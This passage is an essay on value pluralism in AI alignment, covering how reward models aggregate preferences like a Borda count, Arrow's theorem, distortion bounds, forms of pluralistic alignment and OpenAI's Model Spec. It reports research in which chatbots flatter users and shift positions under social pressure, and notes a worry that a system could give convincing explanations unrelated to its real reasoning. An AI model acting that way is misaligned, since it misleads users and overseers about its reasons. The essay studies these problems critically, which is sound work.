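A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But if the developer samples the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, so B ranks first. Under these scores, 63 per cent of people would prefer B to A, but only 45 per cent do. The formula cannot match all three percentages, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

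Training can then exaggerate the gap. If the chatbot originally gave the three answers equally often, mild training on these scores would make it give B 55 per cent of the time, A 33 per cent and C 12 per cent. If the developer multiplied the scores by ten, it would give B more than 99 per cent of the time.

The result matches the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that reward models of this kind rank answers by their Borda scores if the developer has enough comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example in which three of five people like blue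 best but the method favours red.

B is not obviously the wrong answer, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. A developer who wants to avoid offending a large minority therefore has a reason to prefer the Borda count to majority rule. Halpern and colleagues report the usual complaint against the Borda count, which is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Choosing between the two rules means choosing between the wishes of a majority and the objections of a minority, and the developer makes that choice even if nobody at the company has thought about voting.

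A small change in how the developer prepares the data can reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace a split among annotators with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. In this example, the data would then record only that A is better than B and C, so A would get the highest score. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose choosing the voting rule deliberately. They design several penalties for a reward model's wrong predictions, each of which approximates a different voting rule.

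### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule of a very general kind has some defect. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always do all of the following:

- produce a consistent overall ranking;
- rank X above Y when everybody prefers X;
- rank X and Y only by how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options;
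- prevent one person's ranking from always deciding the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition. If the developer leaves out C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 55 to 45, although no one has changed their mind about A or B. Majority voting can break the first condition. If a third of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

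*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no method of combining different preferences is neutral between values. It concedes that the theorem does not apply directly, because Arrow considered rankings, whereas a reward model fits numerical scores to probabilities. The conclusion still seems right, and the three answers about the father are enough to show it.

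The theorem does not show that pluralism is true, because it is about many people rather than many values and applies equally to a hundred followers of Bentham. But one person can face the same problem as a group. If the woman cares about her freedom, her father's dignity and his safety, she might rank the answers differently by each. If she then compared the answers in pairs, choosing whichever more of her values favoured, she could end up preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. This gives pluralists who rely on judgement a reason to avoid such mechanical rules.

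The Borda count also gives people an incentive to lie. If the 55 who prefer the care home pretend to rank the nurse last, A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 50 and B wins 45. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Its main example is a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's wishes. Most people would not want their chatbot's views on euthanasia to depend on who was picked.

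Near-duplicate answers can also distort the outcome. Suppose the developer adds a slightly clumsier version of A, which everyone ranks just below the original. A now wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 63 per cent, so A overtakes B because the care-home advice appears twice. This matters in practice because chatbots generate many of the answers that annotators compare, and they often produce the same advice in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer has to specify how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

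### How far can training depart from what people want?

An annotator who slightly prefers one answer makes the same click as one who strongly prefers it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much utility can be lost as a result. They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and that people choose more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. A number called β sets how reliable they are. When β is 5, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from the other chooses the better answer 99 per cent of the time, but someone who gets 0.1 and 0 does so only 62 per cent of the time.

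In an example based on one of their proofs, 20 people out of 100 get a utility of 1 from answer X and 0 from answer Y, while the other 80 get 0 from X and 0.1 from Y. The 20 nearly always choose X, and the 80 choose it 38 per cent of the time, mostly because they care little which answer they get. X wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the developer sees a tie, although the average utility of X is 0.20 and that of Y is 0.08.

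Gölz and colleagues define an alignment method's **distortion** as the best average utility that a system could have achieved divided by the average utility that it does achieve, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A reward model trained in the usual way can do worse, though its distortion cannot exceed the square of this number, about 6.4, as long as the developer sets no limit on how far training may change the chatbot. Developers usually do set a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. For some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper limit at all.

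These are worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots, but they show that a system trained on everybody's choices need not be good for people even on average. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model judging answers by a limited set of features can score X below Y even when every annotator prefers X, because scoring X lower helps it fit other comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues favour an alternative, Nash learning, which does not use scores. The developer trains the chatbot towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. This achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.5 when β is 5, even when the developer limits how far the chatbot may change. In the case where majorities form a cycle, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time. But when one answer beats every other, as the care home does, Nash learning without such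 a limit always gives that answer, even though 45 people like it least.

The guarantee also assumes that average utility is the right thing to care about. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness will prefer the first. Detecting the difference takes at least two comparisons per annotator, and two are enough under certain conditions. Asking more questions therefore helps the developer pursue fairness as well as average utility, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

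### If values have no common unit

Value pluralists have a further objection to scores, which would apply even with only one annotator. Suppose a widower asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called an ambulance sooner. One possible answer is candid and another is consoling. Perhaps neither is better, as with Raz's careers in law and music. Correcting a clumsy sentence in the candid answer would then improve it without making it better than the consoling one.

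No set of scores can represent this. The improved candid answer must score higher than the original. The consoling answer must score at least as high as the improved one but no higher than the original, and no number can meet both conditions. Anyone who agrees with Regan that people hesitate only out of ignorance will think correct scores exist.

A reward model would probably score all three answers nearly equally, because annotators would split about evenly. It would do the same for two answers that differ only in whether they spell "colour" with a *u*. The scores are good enough to predict what people will choose, but they don't show that the widower loses something important whichever answer he gets, while nobody loses much over the spelling. A developer who looked only at the scores would have no reason to tell the widower that another answer was possible.

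Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Berlin. He argues that if values have no common measure, no consistent utility function can represent them completely, so there are no correct weights for a developer to discover. He also doubts that written principles avoid the problem. An instruction to be helpful and harmless, he says, states the conflict between the two without resolving it.

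Some researchers try to keep the values separate by scoring each answer for honesty, kindness and safety, and discarding an answer only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement, but points out that the system must still choose one of the remaining answers. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking a person every time would be too slow for a chatbot with millions of users.

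His point also weakens the case against scores. If the system must answer the widower, a trade-off between candour and consolation is unavoidable, so pluralists can't fairly object that the developer has made one. Making it also doesn't show that the developer believes in a common unit. Spizzirri moves too quickly from "there is no correct general weighting" to the conclusion that any weighting in a particular case must be arbitrary. Berlin and Williams found the same confusion in Crowder.

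However, the scale of the decision matters. A nurse answering the widower can look at his face, and a nurse in another hospital may decide differently. A chatbot with one reward model may resolve the same conflict the same way for everyone who asks. If several answers are reasonable, giving millions of people only one of them removes variety that would otherwise have existed, even if that answer is a good one.

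### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect many value systems instead of one average. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it, which *VALUEFLOW* (2026) also uses. **Overton pluralism** means the system sets out the full range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public finds acceptable.) **Steerable pluralism** means the system can answer from a chosen outlook, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one. **Distributional pluralism** means the system gives each answer as often as a given population would.

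The question about the elderly father shows how these differ from one another and from a single score:

| Method | What the daughter receives |
|---|---|
| One score, fitted to all pairs equally | The nurse |
| One score, fitted to majority choices | The care home |
| Overton pluralism | The case for each answer that someone might reasonably give |
| Steerable pluralism | The answer that fits the outlook she has chosen |
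| Distributional pluralism, matching first choices | The care home with a 55 per cent chance, the nurse with a 45 per cent chance |

Only Overton pluralism closely resembles value pluralism, because it can show one person several values that bear on her decision. Steerable pluralism could give every user an assistant that recognises a single value. Distributional pluralism may mean only that a Catholic answer appears in one conversation and a Marxist answer in the next, just as Catholics and Marxists can live on the same street without any of them being a value pluralist. Distributional pluralism also seems an odd way to give advice, since the daughter has no reason to want an answer that depends on chance.

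Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system can look pluralist across all its users without being pluralist in any one conversation. Chatbots trained on human approval tend to agree with their users. If 55 people told a chatbot they favoured a care home, 45 told it they favoured a nurse, and it agreed with all of them, a developer who counted its answers would find that they matched the population's views exactly. Yet nobody would have heard a reason to doubt their own view, so the conversations would have given them no practice in tolerating objections.

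Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a sample of 198, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a sample of 100. Both models are now well behind the best available. The questions were ones on which people's values conflict, and the score was meant to distinguish changes of position prompted by a new argument from those prompted only by pressure. Both models tended to move towards the user's view and scored low on the quality of their reasons for doing so. The researchers call the test a small illustration, and admit that someone has to decide which reasons count as "principled" and that this decision may reflect that person's own outlook. The test partly supports their worry about agreeable chatbots, but it does not show how common the problem is in ordinary use or in newer models.

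### Many values and an intolerant user

An AI system can be pluralist about values and still impose one weighting of them on everyone, like the ruler who closed the theatres despite knowing that art was valuable. A chatbot might tell every daughter in the country that freedom, dignity and family duty all matter, and then advise all of them to choose the care home.

Steerable systems avoid this by letting users choose the weighting, but some users are intolerant. An official could set the system to the outlook of a state church and have it write a thousand letters refusing building permits to other churches. The system would respect the official's values, but the recipients would have no say. Systems that match a population's views have a similar drawback. If 30 per cent of people want to close a minority's temples, such a system will argue for closing them in 30 conversations out of 100.

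Overton pluralism depends on someone deciding which answers are reasonable. If the developer draws the range too narrowly, the system will omit the views of unpopular minorities, but a range wide enough to include everyone's views will include those of people who want to persecute their neighbours. The developer therefore needs something like the moral minimum that Berlin and Gray added to pluralism. As with theirs, the existence of many values does not determine what that minimum should contain.

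*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that pluralistic alignment removes the need for a single target, because different people can set their own. This works best when one person's choice has little effect on anyone else. A chatbot can recommend prayer to one user and meditation to another. But a system that assigns hospital beds has to decide how to rank the sickest patients against those who have waited longest, and it cannot follow every patient's preference.

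### A fixed floor of values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum standard that no user can lower, to deal with intolerant and mistaken preferences. The system should aim for competence, by which they mean solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may pursue that aim. Within those limits, it can adapt its language and manners to the user and accommodate a wide range of legitimate trade-offs between values. If no acceptable answer is possible, it refuses.

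They do not allow the system to trade these limits for a better result. For example, it may help write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They consider a harder case in which exaggerating a treatment's benefits would make a patient more likely to follow it. The system may choose its emphasis carefully, as an honest doctor would, but it may not lie, even for the patient's own good.

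Their strongest argument is that people's immediate reactions often conflict with what they say they want. Users ask for accurate answers but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so a system trained on approval learns to flatter. This is a good reason not to treat every preference as a value. Pluralists can accept this, because believing in many basic values does not require believing in incompatible sets of facts about vaccines.

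A pluralist may be less happy with a rule that honesty always comes before kindness, since pluralists reject fixed rankings of this sort. Kazeev and Phan can defend the rule as liberals defend a constitution. A system that may lie whenever it judges the lie beneficial will sometimes judge badly, and users couldn't tell when. They also admit that the rule is less rigid in practice. Customers would abandon an assistant that lectured them about every sales pitch, so Kazeev and Phan recommend a standard of integrity higher than that of the surrounding society but short of perfection.

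Lawfulness is the part of the floor that does least to protect tolerance. If a country requires printers to have a licence, a lawful system might refuse to help an unlicensed printer. Kazeev and Phan answer that they mainly want to prevent things like bribery, fabricated evidence and arbitrary power, and that the system need not carry out every lawful request. If a law requires the system to leave something out, it should leave out as little as possible and disclose the omission if it can. If a law requires it to state a falsehood, it should decline to discuss the subject, provided the law permits silence.

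That would stop a system from declaring a banned religion false when its own evidence suggests otherwise. But Kazeev and Phan's floor protects people less well from intolerance than from deception, because they judge the rule of law partly by whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone alike, and a government could enforce a ban on a religion in just that way. A developer who wants to protect religious minorities has to add that protection separately and explain why this value belongs in the floor and others do not.

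### Keeping disagreement visible and decisions revisable

Other writers worry more about who sets the values and whether anyone can change them. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is aligned with human values in general. In his example, police use a system trained on past arrests to predict crime. If the arrest records are biased, the people harmed most by the predictions also have the least chance to correct them. A right to see and contest the decisions might give them that chance, but a better average of everyone's preferences would not.

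Spizzirri objects to closing written values to revision, not to written values as such. His reason is that new technology can change what the words mean. For example, an early system might satisfy a demand for "transparency" by explaining its answers clearly. A later system could satisfy the same rule as written with clear, convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers.

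This is close to Mill's argument that we may rely on a belief only while people remain free to refute it. His reasoning applies with some force to a developer, whose views about honesty or harm can be wrong and whose mistakes may reach millions of people within days. But a revisable system will not necessarily improve. A government or a majority of users could press a developer to remove a protection for a minority. The believers whose religion is banned would then prefer a set of minimum protections that nobody can revise.

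The two proposals conflict less than they appear to, because revision depends on some protections. People can contest a decision only if they can find out that a system made it, get a truthful account of the reasons, and complain without punishment. Kazeev and Phan's rule of honesty would help with the first two, and a developer could make that rule very hard to change while leaving the balance between candour and consolation open to revision. Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal to make disagreement visible would also help, since users are more likely to question a trade-off when they know about it.

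There is still disagreement over who should decide. A floor lets a developer act before everyone has agreed, which matters if someone is about to use the system to forge evidence. Public procedures are slower, and people with little time or money often don't take part. But a company that sets the floor alone may mistake its own outlook for the minimum that all decent people accept, and its users may not notice.

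### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, companies that build products on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the remaining limits.

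This sets fixed limits and leaves people a good deal of freedom within them. The daughter can tell the model that her religion requires her to care for her father at home, and it can help her plan accordingly, but she cannot remove the boundaries that OpenAI has set. OpenAI does not fully rank the five values, although it calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and the Spec has a chain of command that decides which instructions take priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the values often conflict. He complains that many of the Spec's new examples have an obvious answer, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

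One passage he quotes warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as her decision. Berlin made the same objection to rulers who confuse what people would choose if they were wiser with what they do choose. The passage doesn't depend on pluralism, and Mill or Dworkin could have accepted it. It protects users by leaving the decision to them, however many values are involved.

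A written standard also has to affect how the model behaves. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The protection also covers users better than it covers non-users affected by a system. An official who refuses permits to a minority church is exercising his own agency, so the model has to rely on its other values, such as minimising harm, to decide whether to help him.

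OpenAI alone writes the Spec, which Mowshowitz notes is the only source of the model's highest-ranking instructions. In that respect the company resembles a ruler who grants his subjects wide freedom under laws that only he can change. Its power is still much more limited, because a user who dislikes the boundaries can switch to another company's chatbot. But someone whose welfare office uses the system to assess her claim cannot switch, and she may never learn which values affected the assessment or who decided how much each counted.
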